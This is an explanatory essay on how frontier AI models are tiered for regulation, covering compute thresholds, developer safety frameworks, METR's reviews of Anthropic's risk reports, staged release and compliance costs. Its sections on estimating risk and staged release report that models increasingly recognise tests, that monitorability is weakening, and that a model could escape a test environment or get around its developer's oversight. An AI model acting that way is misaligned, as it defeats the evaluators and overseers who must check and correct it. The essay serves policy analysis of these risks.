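More compute generally makes a model more capable, but the compute needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve. Suppose it falls by two thirds each year. A capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three, which is below even the EU's line. As developers spend more on training, a growing number of unremarkable models will also cross that line. Over time, a fixed line can therefore both over-classify more models and under-classify more models.

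Training compute is also a poor measure of what a model learned or what people can do with it. Two models trained with equal compute may differ greatly in how much information they can provide about making pathogens, if one developer removed that material from the training data. A model can also perform better when it spends longer working on an answer, and that computation happens after training. Publishing a model's weights (the files that contain its parameters) lets anyone remove its safeguards but doesn't change its training compute.

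When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute a language model used, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. That is reasonable for research, but it would be circular for a regulator that uses compute to predict capability, because the estimate is already based on capability.

The Commission can change its threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. At the time, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

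One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could manage that many. But a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer because another company trains a bigger one, so a moving threshold would suit duties that apply before release better than duties that should last as long as people use the model.

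### Thresholds that developers write themselves

A capability threshold is closer to what regulators care about. For example, a developer might require stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer then tests each new model for signs of that ability.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies heavily on such thresholds. It is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that their models haven't reached, and explain when they would consider the risk acceptable. They must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They also send the Commission's AI Office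 a report on each model before releasing it. Each company drafts its own tiers, which the office can then question.

SB 53 gives the developer more freedom. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify where those thresholds should be. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework, though the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

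Developers use that freedom. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. A company may revise a threshold because it has learned that the old wording measured the wrong thing, or because it wants to avoid the threshold, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

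*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays two criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. The first is that the current version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. The second is that Anthropic created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside that policy, with no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. The second criticism points to a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own promises, because such a law gives the company a reason to promise less in the document being enforced.

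China and Singapore have no comparable tier. China's filing rules depend on influence over the public, so they can cover a modest chatbot and exclude a powerful model that a company uses only internally. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework does consider how intelligent a system is. Singapore offers guidance and testing tools for generative AI but has no compute or capability threshold in law.

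### Where people come in

These frontier rules involve the developer's staff and managers, outside evaluators and the officials who receive incident reports. None of the rules requires a person to approve a model's output or watch it work. If an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, the EU's duty of human oversight will apply to the hiring system, whatever the model's tier.

The rules treat missing oversight as a source of danger. Signatories of the Code of Practice consider the level of human oversight when they assess a model's risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally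 gets around their oversight.

This makes sense for a model, because nobody yet knows which of its millions of uses would need a supervisor. It also means that a top-tier model gets more tests, security and paperwork, but humans oversee what it does only if the developer or a customer chooses to provide that oversight.

### How well can anyone estimate the risk?

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

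In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different risk, that a model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had rated this risk low as of July. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

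The argument that a model is low-risk because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. It can justify a low tier for the July models, but it gives a regulator almost no evidence about their successors.

METR had much more access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data. It estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

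Much of the dispute about Anthropic's report concerns whether the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic put the speed-up below that factor in the public version but considered it plausible in the private version that the company had exceeded it. METR's interval includes two, so the data can't settle the question. The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only the part caused by AI. If the rate rose to 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.7 times the old rate.

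In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could worsen the risk under discussion, but the redactions leave the public relying on one evaluator's account.

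Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. Acting on a forecast is sensible when progress is this fast, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for proof will have them too late. But the tier then rests on the company's private expectations, which an outsider can dispute even less easily than a test result.

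Tests are becoming less informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

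Monitoring a model after release could make up for weak tests, but this too is getting harder. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight of AI might erode. They did this work for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. A developer that plans to release a model in a low tier and correct the tier later if it proves wrong is relying on those properties.

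### Treating a model as high-tier until someone shows otherwise

If nobody can estimate a model's risk, a regulator could start it in the strictest tier and make the developer prove that it belongs lower. The EU does a version of this for models above its compute threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the most evidence and the most money at stake, and prevents it from benefiting from its own failure to look for dangers.

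Keeping a frontier model in the top tier until it is proven to be lower-risk works only if such proof is possible. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model causes a serious failure in fewer than one use in a million, a developer would need about three million representative trials without a failure. If the model can detect that it is being tested, the trials aren't representative and no number of them is enough. METR's staff spent weeks inside Anthropic and still had "significant uncertainty" about how to interpret much of the evidence. A regulator that insisted on proof might never move a capable model out of the top tier.

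Showing that a model lacks an ability is easier than showing that it has the ability but won't misuse it. A developer can often show that a small model fails at every step of planning a cyberattack, even with expert help. So the presumption is most useful for screening out the many ordinary models that cross a fixed compute threshold, which is roughly what the EU's rebuttal procedure allows. For the few most capable models, it mostly determines how they are treated until their risk is known.

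### Releasing in stages

A developer can instead give a model to a few users first, learn from how they use it, and change its tier as evidence comes in. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and restricted access to selected organisations, which used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

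Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an outside review from that month, suggests why staging the release was reasonable. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Before release, Anthropic would have had to choose one tier for a model that was far ahead in one respect and perhaps not in the other. Even if restricting it for two months was a mistake, it was a much smaller one than releasing it to anyone who could pay, including criminals. If the trend held, other developers would reach the same ability within about seven months, so the restriction's main benefit was the head start it gave defenders.

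The case also shows that a first stage may reveal little about how determined attackers would try to get past a model's safeguards. The organisations Anthropic selected were given access to secure their own software. Their use could show what the model was capable of, but few of them would have tried to get past its safeguards. The June launch therefore depended on safeguards that the April users hadn't tested as attackers would. Anthropic alone decided who got access, what evidence was enough and when to move to the next stage, and a company that earns money from wider release has a reason to find the evidence sufficient.

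Staged release can't help once a step is irreversible. A developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Staged release also begins too late for some risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. A model can speed up its developer's research or escape from a test environment before it has any outside users. Internal use would therefore have to be a stage too, with its own evidence and limits.

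### One floor for every frontier developer

A government can also avoid estimating each model's risk by imposing the same minimum duties on everyone who trains a frontier model. The American state laws come close to this uniform mandate. They require every large developer above the threshold to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, even if the developer is convinced its model is harmless. California also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

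Like other uniform rules, a floor works without a correct estimate of risk, and its incident reports provide evidence needed for the other approaches. Its scope is less of a problem than that of most uniform rules because only a few companies train models at this scale.

It is hard to decide how high to set the minimum requirement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A minimum that every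 company already meets adds no burden and changes little, though it may make it awkward for a company to do less later.

The state laws are stronger because they carry penalties, but they mostly require developers to disclose what they do. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it. Stricter minimum requirements could include outside evaluators with the access METR had, secure storage of model weights, and monitoring of internal use. These would be worth having for almost any frontier model, so legislators could justify them without knowing a model's exact risk. Deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release would still require a judgment about that model.

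### Who can afford precaution

Critics of this precaution argue that it puts too many harmless models under strict rules and protects large firms from competition. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for lawyers and evaluators that a start-up couldn't afford. Delay also hurts users, because a hospital or small software company that isn't on a developer's list of selected organisations has to wait for tools that its larger rivals may already have.

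The strength of this objection depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then cost about $14 million, and one of 10<sup>26</sup> about $140 million, not counting staff, data and failed attempts. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would add 36 percent to the cost of the smaller run and less than 4 percent to that of the larger. The objection is weak at the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, because anyone who can afford the training can afford the tests, and the revenue condition exempts most newcomers. It is much more serious at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, and will grow more so as chips get cheaper. Raising the EU's threshold, or making rebuttal quick for models well behind the frontier, would answer much of the objection.

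Large developers also help write the rules. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version, which he presents as a commercial sacrifice. A competitor could just as easily see a leading company shaping duties it was already equipped to meet. The law's text would be the same either way, so it is better to look at which companies each duty burdens. Outside evaluation of internal models falls almost entirely on the few companies at the frontier, while documentation for every model above 10<sup>25</sup> falls increasingly on everyone else.

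Exempting small developers is also risky, because revenue indicates how much a company can pay but not how capable its model is. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no product could train a model far above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still avoid most of SB 53's duties. If training methods keep improving, a company below every threshold will eventually be able to match the capabilities of the models Anthropic restricted in April.
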